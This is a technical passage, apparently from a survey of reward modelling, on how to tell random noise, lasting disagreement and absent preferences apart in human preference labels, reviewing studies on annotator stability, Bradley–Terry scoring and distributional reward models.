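Polling the same people again, even anonymously, helps distinguish fixed disagreement from wavering. If fifty of a hundred labellers always choose A and the other fifty always choose B, a second poll must also give fifty votes for A. If each labeller instead chooses independently between A and B with equal probability, the second poll has only an 8% chance of giving fifty.

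### Asking the same person twice

It is more efficient to record which two answers came from the same person. If the answers are independent given the person, somebody who chooses A with probability p_i gives the same answer twice with probability 1 − 2p_i(1 − p_i). Averaged over people, this gives

agreement = 1 − 2E[p_i(1 − p_i)].

People agree with their own earlier choices 50% of the time in the population where everyone wavers and 100% of the time in the one where everyone has a settled view. Two different people disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). Subtracting the rate at which people disagree with themselves leaves 2Var(p_i), twice the between-person variance.

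Most real populations would fall in between. If half the labellers choose A with probability 0.9 and half with probability 0.1, a labeller asked twice gives the same answer 82% of the time, and the variance divides into 0.09 within people and 0.16 between them. An ensemble with half its members predicting 0.9 and half predicting 0.1 has the same variance split, but there the 0.16 counts as epistemic.

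Two answers per person reveal the between-person variance but not how leanings are distributed across people. A population in which 32% always choose A, 32% always choose B and 36% choose at random has the same 82% agreement and between-person variance of 0.16 as the previous population, even though everybody in the previous population leans one way. Three answers per person would not distinguish the two populations either. With four, the share of people who give the same answer every time would be 66% in the previous population and 69% in this one, so the developer would need a large sample to tell them apart.

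Memory breaks the independence condition. Suppose all the labellers are wavering, but 60% of them remember their first answer and repeat it. The other 40% agree with themselves half the time, so overall agreement is 80%. The formula then attributes 0.15 of the 0.25 variance to differences between people, when the true figure is zero. A developer can reduce the problem by waiting longer before repeating a question and placing other comparisons in between. But people may change their minds during a long wait, and a real change then looks like noise within a person.

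Habits cause a similar error. A careless labeller who always clicks on the left-hand response makes the same choice every time if the order stays the same, but reverses it whenever the developer swaps the order. Randomising the order makes this labeller appear to choose at random, which is closer to the truth. No similar fix works for a labeller who always picks the shorter response, because that habit produces choices as consistent as a real preference would.

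Even if memory and habit don't affect their choices, a careless labeller and one who is torn between the options may both choose A half the time, so the developer needs a different kind of answer to tell them apart.

### Letting people decline to choose

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, work out what each kind of record can establish. In their model, a person may prefer A, prefer B or give neither answer, which could mean a tie, a refusal or an inability to compare. They describe each comparison with three quantities:

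- direction, d: the share of responses that favour A minus the share that favour B
- persistent disagreement, v: the variance between people in their own average direction, which equals 4Var(p_i)
- non-binary share, n: the share of responses that favour neither.

In a forced choice, the model has people with no preference toss a fair coin. Anonymous votes then determine d and nothing else. The other two quantities can take any non-negative values that satisfy

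n ≤ 1 − |d| and v ≤ 1 − n − d².

If the votes split evenly, d is 0, and any n and v that add up to 1 or less are possible. The table shows the three extremes.

| Population | Single forced votes | Same person agrees on two forced votes | Result if people may decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone chooses at random | 50–50 | 50% | 50–50, nobody declines |
| Two groups with settled, opposite views | 50–50 | 100% | 50–50, nobody declines |
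| Nobody has a preference | 50–50 | 50% | Everybody declines |

The developer needs both repeated votes and an option to decline to tell the three populations apart. Repeated votes determine v, which identifies the second population, but they give the same result for the first and third. An option to decline determines n, which identifies the third, but it doesn't distinguish random choice from settled opposition.

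A lopsided vote is ambiguous as well. If 70% of votes go to A, d is 0.4 and n could be as high as 0.6. In that case, 40% of people prefer A, nobody prefers B, and the other 60% have no preference and choose by coin toss, which gives each side another 30% of the votes. The same 70% could also mean that 30% of people firmly prefer B.

People who can't decide may lean towards whichever response looks safer or is easier to read, rather than choosing as if by a fair coin. The votes then don't even show which response more people prefer. Suppose half of the labellers firmly prefer the plain reply about the father's diagnosis, and the other half can't rank the two replies but all click on the comforting one when they have to choose. The votes split 50–50, although everyone who has a preference prefers the plain reply.

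An option to decline can also produce ambiguous records. With a single button, a labeller who finds the replies equally good and one who finds them impossible to compare leave the same record. Saravanan and colleagues show that separate buttons would solve this in their model, but they assume that people press a button when, and only when, it describes their state. A hurried worker might press "can't decide" to reach the next task sooner, and a conscientious one might feel obliged to choose a reply even when neither seems better.

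Asking the same question more than once, with the option to decline each time, combines the two methods and gives some protection. If half of all responses are refusals, repetition shows whether the same half of the people decline every time or everybody declines half the time. It also shows whether people who often decline tend to favour one response when they do choose. Consistent refusal is better evidence of real difficulty than occasional refusal, although a worker who habitually skips hard questions would also refuse consistently.

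Saravanan and colleagues point out that persistent disagreement could reflect lasting differences in values, different grading standards, or different readings of the task, such as whether the grieving user wants information or reassurance. Repeated votes can show that a difference lasts, but not which of these explains it.

Saravanan and colleagues simulated three kinds of comparison, each calling for a different action: averaging out noise, personalising responses or asking for more information. They tested whether a program could choose the right action. All three kinds had identical forced-choice statistics, so the program could do no better than guess from those votes alone. Adding repeated votes let it recognise comparisons that called for personalising, and adding an option for voters to decline let it recognise those that called for more information. It chose correctly for all three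 kinds only when it had both additions.

Their guarantees imply that, for a single comparison where v and n are both 0.2 away from the thresholds that separate the actions, about 15,300 single votes, 3,800 pairs of repeated votes and 240 votes with an option to decline are enough to be 95% sure of the right action. These are worst-case figures, and the simulations needed far fewer votes. Even so, a developer could more realistically collect the extra answers for a small sample of comparisons and estimate how common each kind of variation is. That estimate would not show which kind explains any particular split outside the sample.

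### Hidden context and the Borda count

A reward model trained on anonymous votes gives each response a single score, so it combines people's views even if the developer didn't choose how. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies the result. It uses "hidden context" to mean anything that affects people's choices but isn't an input to the reward model, including who is answering, which instructions they followed and momentary lapses of judgement. Hidden context covers all the explanations of the 50–50 split, since the reward model's input includes neither the labeller's values nor the user's unstated reason for asking.

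A Bradley–Terry model provably ranks responses by their Borda count if there are unlimited votes, every pair is compared equally often, and the model can give each response any score. A response's Borda count is the average probability that it wins against the alternatives.

The reason lies in the training penalty. At the best fit, a small change in the score of response A must leave the total penalty unchanged. Working out the slope of the penalty turns this into a condition on A's wins:

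sum over other responses c of σ(r(A) − r(c)) = sum over c of P(A chosen over c).

So for each response, the model's predicted wins add up to the response's actual wins. A higher score always means more predicted wins, so the response with more actual wins must get the higher score. (The full proof also allows for a small penalty on large scores, which *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) leaves out of its version.)

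As a result, two replies can split the votes evenly and still get different scores. Suppose the developer adds a third reply to the grieving user, C, which offers sympathy and ignores the question. Half the labellers value honesty most and rank the replies A, B, C. The other half value comfort most and rank them B, C, A. The plain reply A gets 50% of the votes against each of the others, while B gets 50% against A and 100% against C. The Borda counts are 0.5 for A, 0.75 for B and 0.25 for C.

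Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to these votes puts B ahead of A by about 0.76 points and predicts that 68% of people would choose B over A, although the true figure is 50%. With β at 0.1, a lead of that size multiplies the odds of the comforting reply over the plain one by about 1,900. Without C, which is nobody's first choice, A and B would have equal scores. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) defines the Borda count relative to the mix of responses that people compare. Under that definition, a developer can change the ranking by changing the mix, even if nobody's preferences change.

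Many datasets contain only two responses to each prompt. The Borda count of each response is then its share of the votes, and a model that scored each response independently would rank the two by majority. Training a real reward model on one prompt also changes its scores on others, so the theorem describes a tendency and doesn't give exact scores for a trained network.

Votes also leave out how much each choice matters to people. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users are wealthy and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students from low-income families. If 80% of users lose 1 point of benefit from reading about it and the other 20% gain 20 points, the average gain is 3.2 points, but 80% of votes go against including the information. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method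 can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited votes.

They also find that pooling does no harm when the hidden context adds the same kind of independent random error to every response, because the Bradley–Terry ranking then matches the ranking by average benefit. Random lapses of attention might come close to meeting these conditions. Opposed values don't, because they raise the benefit of a response for some people and lower it for others.

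### What comparisons say about the variance of a score

As a remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues give each response a distribution of scores instead of a single score. In one version, the reward model outputs the mean and variance of a bell curve, much like Lou and colleagues' design. The variance is supposed to represent hidden context rather than a shortage of data, so it need not shrink as votes accumulate.

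The three replies show how such a model could learn a variance from votes. Reply A gets 50% against both B and C, even though everyone prefers B to C. A Gaussian model can fit this almost exactly if it gives A a very wide distribution, so that the gap between B and C hardly matters when either competes with A. The large variance then correctly marks A as the reply that divides people. But if A were so long that everyone skipped it and clicked at random whenever it appeared, the votes would be the same and the large variance would reflect inattention instead.

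On real data, the method did detect a hidden context that Siththaranjan and colleagues already knew about. In the comparisons they used, some labellers judged how helpful responses were and others how harmless. The text of the conversations explained 89% of the variation in scores for a model trained only on the helpfulness judgments, 77% for one trained only on the harmlessness judgments, and 53% for one trained on both. This is good evidence that the method detects a mixture of standards, but the researchers leave open the conditions under which it would recover the true distribution of scores.

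One obstacle is that comparisons don't fix the scale. If response 1 has mean score μ₁ and standard deviation s₁, and response 2 has μ₂ and s₂, the Gaussian model gives

P(1 chosen over 2) = Φ((μ₁ − μ₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell curve falls below z. Adding the same number to both means changes nothing, and neither does multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same positive number. A lead of 1 point with standard deviations of 0.5 gives a choice probability of 92%, and so does a lead of 10 points with standard deviations of 5. The variance of each score is 0.25 in the first case and 25 in the second, so a rule such as "ask a person if the variance exceeds 1" has no fixed meaning.

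The Bradley–Terry model avoids this by assuming a fixed noise scale. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes the model as the special case in which the difference between two scores has logistic noise with a scale of 1. This assumption sets the units of the scores but doesn't measure anything about the people making the choices.

For a single comparison, the ambiguity goes beyond units. If the votes split evenly, a model that gives both options the same mean fits them perfectly, whatever the two standard deviations are. The split then provides no information about either variance, so any variance the model outputs must come from other comparisons or from how the network generalises.

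Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, fix the scale with extra labels on individual responses. They choose two thresholds, t₁ and a higher one, t₂, and ask whether the quality of a response reaches each. This is like grading it bad, normal or good. Let q₁ and q₂ be the probabilities that it reaches each threshold. Under the Gaussian model,

q₁ = Φ((μ − t₁) / s) and q₂ = Φ((μ − t₂) / s).

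Applying the inverse of Φ to both sides and writing z₁ and z₂ for the results gives two linear equations:

μ − t₁ = s z₁ and μ − t₂ = s z₂.

Subtracting the second from the first removes μ, which leaves

s = (t₂ − t₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and μ = t₁ + s z₁.

Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1. If a response reaches the lower one 69% of the time and the higher one 31% of the time, z₁ is 0.5 and z₂ is −0.5, so the response has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1. If the figures are 60% and 40%, the mean is still 0.5 but the standard deviation is about 2. One threshold would give only one equation, which can't determine both the mean and the standard deviation. The numbers assigned to the thresholds set the units, as those assigned to the freezing and boiling points of water do for a thermometer.

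The derivation is correct, and the method recovered both the means and the standard deviations in a simulation where the anchor labels came from the true distribution of quality. In practice, the source of the labels is a problem because preference datasets rarely include grades for individual responses. Fang and colleagues instead generated the labels with an existing reward model, Skywork, or with DeepSeek language models acting as judges. They set the thresholds at the 25th and 75th percentiles of the resulting scores.

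A reward model such as Skywork gives the same response the same score every time, and Fang and colleagues set the DeepSeek judges to vary as little as possible. The true probability that a response reaches a threshold is therefore close to 0 or 1. The formula then gives a standard deviation near zero for a response between the thresholds and no definite value for one outside them. The trained network still outputs a positive standard deviation, partly because it can't perfectly predict the judge's grade from the text and partly because it also has to fit the human votes. The reported variance therefore combines human disagreement with the network's own uncertainty about another model's grade, which is usually called epistemic uncertainty.

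Accuracy doesn't settle whether the variance measures what it is supposed to measure. With training data from MultiPref, anchors raised accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench from 73% for an ordinary Gaussian model to between 78% and 82%. On a second benchmark, the version with labels from DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 58%, just below the 59% of a plain Bradley–Terry model. None of the baselines received the judge's labels, so the gains on RewardBench could come from copying a stronger judge. A fairer test would give a Bradley–Terry model the same labels.

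The choice of data also limits what the variance can reveal about human disagreement. Fang and colleagues counted each tie as half a vote for each side, then discarded every comparison whose votes split evenly. That rule would exclude the two replies about the father's diagnosis. In one of their four datasets, ten reward models rather than people served as the annotators.

A developer could instead ask people for the anchor grades. The scale would then refer to human judgments, and the variance would measure how much people's grades of a response vary. The variance would still combine differences between people with each person's own inconsistency, so the developer would have to ask some people to grade the same response twice to separate the two.

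### Several rewards in place of one

Another approach represents disagreement with a set of reward functions, each of which always favours one response in a given pair. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) looks for a weighted set in which, for every pair of responses A and B, the weighted share of functions that favour A matches the share of annotators who do. Two opposed functions with equal weight would represent the 50–50 case. Developers could use each function to train a separate language model, and a user could pick one model or see answers from both. The method needs votes from several annotators on each comparison, but not their identities.

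A small set of rewards can come close to matching the annotators' vote shares, much as a small opinion poll can estimate the views of a large population. If we could copy the preferences of 25 randomly chosen annotators, the average squared error in the shares would be at most 0.25/25, or 0.01. Finding a perfect match is computationally intractable in general, so Halpern and colleagues train the rewards one at a time, each on the error left by the earlier ones. On four datasets, two to four rewards were usually enough to match the vote shares better than any single reward that always picks a winner. Such a reward is easy to beat on evenly split comparisons, where its squared error is 0.25. A Bradley–Terry model could match an even split exactly by giving both responses equal scores, although it would then train only one language model.

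Halpern and colleagues say they are not recovering the annotators' true preferences, because infinitely many mixtures of people can produce the same vote shares. *Efficient Elicitation of Collective Disagreements* (Ouaguenouni, Garrido-Lucero and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three options. In one population, all six possible rankings are equally common. In the other, half the people rank the options a, b, c and half rank them c, b, a. Every pair splits 50–50 in both populations, so pairwise comparisons can't distinguish them. But if people choose their favourite from all three, each option gets a third of the votes in the first population, while b gets none in the second.

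Ouaguenouni and colleagues prove that the problem extends beyond three options. For any size of menu, some pairs of populations give identical results on every menu up to that size but different results on a larger one. Comparisons of two options are enough if preferences have a suitable structure, for example if everyone has a favourite point on a shared left-to-right scale and ranks options lower the further they lie to either side of it. But a developer who relies on such a structure is assuming part of the answer. Knowing which votes came from the same person would help more directly, since someone who compares every pair reveals a whole ranking, as long as their answers are stable.

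Halpern and colleagues also assume that each annotator's preference is stable, so in their model all the variance in an even split lies between people. A Bradley–Terry model that treats the annotators as interchangeable attributes all of it to variation within people. If the hundred labellers had clicked at random, Halpern and colleagues' method would still fit two opposed rewards to their votes, and the developer might mistake these for two real points of view. The rewards did rank new responses differently, but this doesn't show that they correspond to actual people. To check that, the developer would need to know whether each annotator's votes follow the same reward from one comparison to the next.

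The choice of model also determines how the entropy split labels the uncertainty in a 50–50 record. The split labels all the uncertainty aleatoric for Bradley–Terry models that agree on 0.5. For two opposed rewards, which fit the same record, it labels all the uncertainty epistemic, even if the developer has collected a million votes and knows the population's choice probability almost exactly.

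## Evidence on why people's answers vary

Most preference datasets contain too little information to distinguish careless clicks from stable disagreement. A few include several people's answers to the same comparison, or one person's answers on different days, and researchers have used these to study why answers vary.

### Disagreement between annotators

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied two datasets whose creators had previously published only combined labels. In MultiPref, four people compared each of about 10,000 pairs of responses, marking one response as slightly or significantly better or calling a tie. In HelpSteer2, three to five people scored the helpfulness of each response from 1 to 5, across about 12,000 pairs, and Zhang and colleagues inferred preferences from the differences in score.

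A pair counted as diverging if annotators disagreed about which response was better, unless every judgment was a tie or a slight preference. Annotators diverged on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The original release of HelpSteer2 left out the pairs with the most disagreement, so developers who trained on it would not have seen a comparison like the two replies about the father's diagnosis.

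To find out why people disagreed, the researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and grouped the causes into ten categories. Three of the researchers then classified 50 new pairs from each dataset and agreed moderately well (about 0.6 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). A pair can have several causes, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Class | Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
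|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Request has more than one valid reading | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Limits of the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One response complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
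| Errors | Mistakes or broken output in a response | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual taste and differing interpretations, not from error. The table is good evidence that the responses people disagree about usually differ in ways a reasonable person could care about. It is weaker evidence of why any annotator made a particular choice, because the researchers inferred the causes from the text without asking the annotators. Two responses nearly always differ in length, so a reader could attribute a disagreement to length even if one annotator had chosen at random.

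The "errors" category would not include such clicks either, because it covers mistakes in the responses, which annotators may overlook or judge more or less harshly. The taxonomy has no category for careless annotators, so the low share of errors doesn't show that careless annotators are rare.

### Whether reward models recognise divided opinion

Zhang and colleagues then trained Bradley–Terry reward models, starting from Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and tested them on new pairs of responses. One version was trained on the majority's choice for each pair and another on every annotator's choice. The table gives the average probability that each version assigned to the response it scored higher.

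| Test pairs from MultiPref | Trained on majority choices | Trained on all choices |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators agree on a preference | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| Most annotators call a tie | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Annotators diverge | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Annotators diverge, with significant preferences on both sides | 0.82 | 0.69 |

A prediction of 0.66 for the diverging pairs could be correct, since a pair also counts as diverging if three of the four annotators choose the same response. But the model is no more confident when annotators agree, where the correct figure is close to 1. Training on every choice made the model less confident about all pairs without teaching it which ones people disagree on. On HelpSteer2 the gap was only slightly larger, with predictions of 0.72 when annotators agreed and 0.68 when they diverged.

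The researchers also checked whether a small predicted lead identifies the pairs with strong disagreement. On a measure where guessing scores 0.5, the Bradley–Terry models scored between 0.44 and 0.49. The entropy split gives a single Bradley–Terry model the most aleatoric uncertainty where its lead is smallest, so ranking pairs by that uncertainty would find divided opinion no better than guessing. The models' predictions were closest to 0.5 on pairs that most annotators called ties, where people agree that neither response is better.

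A model that gave each response a mean and a variance did somewhat better, scoring 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2. Zhang and colleagues trained it to treat a difference of less than 0.5 points as a tie and one of at least 1.5 as a significant preference. These thresholds fix the scale, which plain comparisons leave undetermined. Another model, which predicted the spread of the 1-to-5 ratings, scored 0.65 on HelpSteer2. Even a score of 0.65 is a weak basis for deciding which comparisons need special treatment.

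Replacing the reward model with a language model judge doesn't solve the problem. The judge that Zhang and colleagues tested picked a winner for 74% of the MultiPref pairs on which annotators disagreed and 73% of the pairs on which they agreed.

### Error, information or an end in itself

What a developer should do with disagreement depends partly on what they think it is. Xu, Santosh and Plank, in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, describe how attitudes have changed in research on language technology. (*Selbstzweck* is German for an end in itself.)

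Early systems performed tasks such as identifying the names in a sentence. Researchers assumed these tasks had one correct answer, so they treated disagreement as error and tried to eliminate it. A developer who takes this view of preferences will use the majority's choice, and will have to drop evenly split comparisons or break the ties arbitrarily.

Disagreement was harder to dismiss in later tasks. In one dataset, a hundred people read that technological advances generally come in waves, and judged whether it follows that advances in electronics come in waves too. Eighty-two said yes, 17 said that it neither follows nor conflicts, and one saw a contradiction. The answer depends on how someone understands the relation between electronics and technology in general. On this view, the disagreement is information that a model misses if it learns only "yes" instead of the proportion of people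 who gave each answer.

Xu and colleagues want to go further and preserve disagreement for its own sake, because it expresses the variety of human values. They argue that chatbots now influence the decisions and political beliefs of very many people, so a dataset that reduces many views to one can affect a whole society. They recommend choosing annotators as carefully as survey respondents, publishing each person's labels, and collecting ratings as well as comparisons. If a system has to reach a single decision, they suggest recording the opposing views, as courts publish dissenting opinions.

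The argument about social influence is a good reason to keep disagreement, but it depends on the effects of discarding disagreement and doesn't establish that disagreement is valuable in itself. Fairness might be a stronger reason, since people who were asked for their views have some reason to object if a developer deletes the unpopular ones. Either way, only views that somebody holds deserve protection, and a random click doesn't express one. Xu and colleagues accept this and exclude misread instructions and slips of the mouse from the variation they want to preserve, though they concede that nobody can yet reliably separate such errors from real disagreement.

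### The same person on different days

One way to study why answers vary is to ask the same person the same question repeatedly. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants could complete up to ten sessions of 60 questions over two weeks. Every session included the same six questions, with the patients and their features reordered to make the repetition harder to notice. In the second, larger study, these six appeared twice per session, and the researchers analysed answers from the 52 people who had given at least 300.

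Stability here means the share of a person's answers to a repeated question that favored the patient they chose more often. It can't fall below 50%, and someone who answered a question 20 times by tossing a coin would average about 59%. In the second study, stability was at least 99% on the three questions where nearly everybody agreed, and between 86% and 88% on the three that divided people.

One of the divisive questions split choices almost evenly, with 52.9% going to patient A. Patient A would gain 10 years of life, had one elderly dependent and had waited five years for a kidney. Patient B would gain 20 years, had no elderly dependents and had waited three. They also differed in weight and in how much they could work after the transplant. Average stability, meaning how often participants chose their usual favourite, was 86.4%. Fifteen participants chose the same patient every time,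 while eight chose their usual favourite less than 70% of the time. The near-even split therefore reflected both disagreement between people and inconsistency within them. From the published average and spread of stability, we can estimate that about 0.15 of the total variance of 0.25 lay between people and 0.10 within them.

Haste doesn't seem to explain why people changed their answers. On this question, answers that went against a person's usual choice took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 seconds for the others. Leaving out the quickest answers to the repeated questions didn't make the rest noticeably more stable. The number of features to compare was not a good explanation either, because the patients in one uncontroversial question differed in all five and stability was still 99%.

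The closeness of the decision was a better predictor. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a Bradley–Terry model to each participant's answers to estimate how much weight the person gave each feature, then used those weights to score the patients. On the divisive questions, people answered more consistently when their scores for the two patients were further apart, with a correlation of 0.43. Part of this correlation is built in because the scores come from the same person's answers, so somebody who wavers between two patients will tend to get similar scores for them. The response times don't have this problem, and they also suggest that people wavered when they found the choice hard.

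Boerstler and colleagues point out that people whose answers change may still have stable principles. For example, someone who is indifferent between two patients could choose a different one each day. But the results fit equally well with someone who cares a great deal about both patients and can't decide between them. Participants had to choose a patient, so their answers don't distinguish indifference from conflict.

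The researchers also trained a separate model on each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. In the second study, models of the same person agreed on 80% of pairs on average, and models of different people on 73%. This gap may understate how much more consistent people are with themselves than with others, because the models of the same person each learned from a single session, while the models of different people learned from all of each person's sessions and so should contain less error. Even for simulated participants who followed a fixed rule perfectly, models from different sessions agreed on only 89% of pairs.

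Some answers may change because people's views change. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), another study of kidney allocation, found that some participants changed how they made decisions, for example by considering fewer factors over time. For participants with unstable answers, the models' error rates rose over time. If these people's answers had varied randomly around a fixed view, the error rates should have stayed about the same. A developer who averages someone's answers from before and after a change of mind may end up with a view that the person never held.

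There is much less evidence about chatbot responses. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared pairs of responses to their own past ChatGPT queries. Only one response in each pair drew on stored information about the person. Ten participants returned after three days and repeated a total of 75 comparisons. They preferred the same response 68% of the time. The figure was 74% if they had originally called it much better and 59% if they had called it slightly better.

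By comparison, two answers from the same person to the near-even kidney question would match about 80% of the time. The gap between the two studies may not mean much, because participants in the chatbot study could also answer "about the same" the second time, which counted as a change. The figure for slight preferences rests on only 29 comparisons and is consistent with random answers. The researchers responded by testing their reward model only on strong preferences. This gives cleaner data but removes the close comparisons, where knowing why answers vary matters most.

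### When there may be no preference to measure

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that some answers vary because the person has no preference to report. The paper draws on sixty years of survey research, beginning with a 1964 study by Philip Converse, who found that many people gave almost random answers when asked the same political question months apart. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes. Psychologists later found that people often form a preference only when asked for one, and that details of the question influence it. For example, people choose differently when told that a treatment has a "90% survival rate" than when told that it has a "10% mortality rate".

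Ghafouri and colleagues sort annotators' responses into four types and recommend a different treatment for each.

- Non-attitudes come from people who have no view and answer because the task requires it. Developers should exclude these answers or give them less weight.
- Constructed preferences are judgments that people put together on the spot from whatever stands out. They carry a weak signal, and developers should improve the questions.
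- Measurement artefacts result from a faulty procedure or a careless reading. Developers should fix the procedure or screen the annotators.
- Genuine preferences reflect a person's values or tastes, even if the person hasn't fully worked them out. Developers should train on them and represent the differences between people.

To tell these types apart, a developer can repeat a question, reword it, change the order of the options or compare answers to related questions. None of these checks will reveal that people understand the criterion differently. One labeller may consistently take "helpful" to mean informative, while another consistently takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Labellers could therefore disagree about the two replies to the grieving user even if they agree about the value of honesty and comfort.

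The researchers looked for repeated ratings in PRISM, a dataset in which people score chatbot responses during conversations. They found 44 cases in which the same person's scores for the same prompt, response and model differed by at least 15 points out of 100. They classified 25 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another gave scores of 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether the rapper Kanye West is a good role model. A reader could see that answer as either balanced or evasive.

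These examples show that scores can be very unstable, but the classification relies heavily on the researchers' judgment of the content. They called a case a non-attitude if they couldn't think of a plausible basis for a preference. Unsurprisingly, they put all 18 cases involving greetings and similar exchanges in that category, and none of the 18 cases about subjective questions, contested values or creative and practical tasks. The paper's abstract warns that the failures it describes are common in the value judgments that matter most for alignment, but in PRISM the evidence for an absence of preference comes entirely from small talk and factual questions.

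The researchers also examined only inconsistent ratings, so the 44 cases don't show how common non-attitudes are overall. Estimates of inconsistency vary widely. In the main analysis, 20% of 683 pairs of similar items had scores at least 15 points apart, but the figure was 55% in a check on a much wider pool of pairs.

To study the effect of wording, Ghafouri and colleagues compared people's ratings of three pairs of requests that the researchers considered equivalent. The ratings came from *PluriHarms* (2026), in which about a hundred people in the United States judged how harmful various requests to an AI system were. In 17% of cases, a person's scores for the two versions differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to one request for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to the other. However, a single researcher decided which requests were equivalent,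 and the raters may have seen real differences. On average, they scored the reactor request that mentioned ignoring alarms 15 points higher than the other.

For 18.6% of requests in the paper, filtering out inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on whether the request was harmful. Inconsistency here means the spread of a person's scores for different requests on the same theme, such as privacy, divided by the spread expected for a random selection of that person's scores. The measure doesn't use repeated questions. Suppose one person gives 100 to every request on a theme, while another gives 20, 60 and 100 to requests of increasing severity. The second person will tend to count as less consistent, even if both would repeat every score exactly a month later.

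People who counted as more consistent also gave harm scores 13 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency biases the results towards permissiveness. But strict judges who often use the top of the scale have less room to vary, so the consistency measure may partly reflect strictness. In that case, filtering for consistency removes people who hold a more permissive view rather than people who have no view.

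The size of the effect is also hard to interpret. The filter kept only the more consistent half of the annotators, and the verdicts came from samples of five. According to the paper's appendix, using this half changed the verdict on 17 requests, and using the less consistent half changed it on 11. Dropping half the annotators at random would also change some verdicts, but the paper doesn't report how many. It also doesn't establish whether filtering improves a reward model.

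Ghafouri and colleagues argue that a better statistical model of noise would not be enough to handle inconsistent answers, because it would not show whether a developer should discard an answer, reword the question or fix the procedure. In reply to the objection that annotators were simply not paying attention, they point out that inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks. That weakens the case for carelessness, but it doesn't show that these people had no preference. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who chooses A in 75% of contexts may have a real but weak preference, and that a very unstable preference can look the same as a non-attitude.

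Their mathematical model makes this harder to see. It allows an annotator to prefer one option, prefer the other or have no genuine preference, and it treats any answer in the last case as noise. A labeller who values both honesty and comfort, and can't rank the two replies, fits neither of the first two cases, so the model would treat them as having no attitude at all. The written categories are broader, since unsettled values can count as genuine, but the practical advice includes dropping questions that most annotators answer inconsistently. That would remove the comparisons people find hardest along with those they don't care about.

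Ghafouri and colleagues also depart from the usual use of "aleatoric" and "epistemic". They suggest calling genuine disagreement aleatoric and unreliable answers epistemic, whereas most work on reward models would call the noise from a careless click aleatoric. Their usage has some logic, because better data collection could remove careless clicks but not real disagreement. A developer who combined the two conventions could count the same click as both kinds of uncertainty.

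### Separating interpretation from labelling error

Both the argument for preserving disagreement and the argument for filtering it require some way to tell a different view from a mistake. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, propose a statistical framework for this. In their model, the label that a person gives to an item depends on five things:

- μ, the interpretation of the item that the population shares
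- δ, the person's own settled departure from that interpretation
- β, how difficult or ambiguous the item is for everyone
- ρ, the person's general habits as a labeller
- σ, passing influences such as tiredness.

Suppose two people label comments as offensive or not. If one thinks sarcasm is harmless and the other thinks it is offensive, the difference between their labels belongs to δ. If both think it is offensive but one regularly fails to notice it, the difference belongs to ρ. Both cases could produce the same labels, so a developer needs to know what each person was trying to say to tell them apart.

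Chew and colleagues tested the framework on VariErr, a dataset of 500 items like the question about electronics. Four annotators labelled each item and wrote their reasons. Two months later, the same annotators judged whether each label and explanation, including their own, made sense, without knowing who had written it. If an annotator rejected their own label and explanation, Chew and colleagues counted the label as an error by that person's own standard.

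The odds that a label departed from the consensus were nine times higher on ambiguous items than on others. This comparison is partly circular, because the researchers used the annotators' own labels to decide which items were ambiguous. But the odds that annotators rejected their own earlier answers were about a third lower on the ambiguous items, which suggests that much of the disagreement was not due to carelessness.

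Chew and colleagues conclude that the task is better described by individual interpretations than by a single truth, but the evidence for this is mixed. They had proposed that individual interpretations dominate if the variance between labellers, and between particular pairs of labellers and judges, is much larger than the variance in item difficulty. The estimates were 0.02 for labellers and 0.23 for pairs, compared with 0.94 for items. The variance between judges was larger, at 1.16, but it may reflect differences in strictness rather than in interpretation. Four people are also too few for a precise estimate of how much people differ. Chew and colleagues warn that people may agree because they share a shortcut or had the same training, so a stable pattern of agreement doesn't prove that there are several valid answers.

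### What the evidence supports in the 50–50 case

Lasting differences between people are the best supported of the four explanations for an even split. Participants answered the near-even kidney question up to 20 times, and more than half of the variance in answers was between participants. *PluriHarms* also found that predictions tailored to individuals were more accurate than predictions based on consensus. Neither result shows that the differences were about values, and participants may have remembered their earlier answers about kidneys, which would make their views look more settled than they were.

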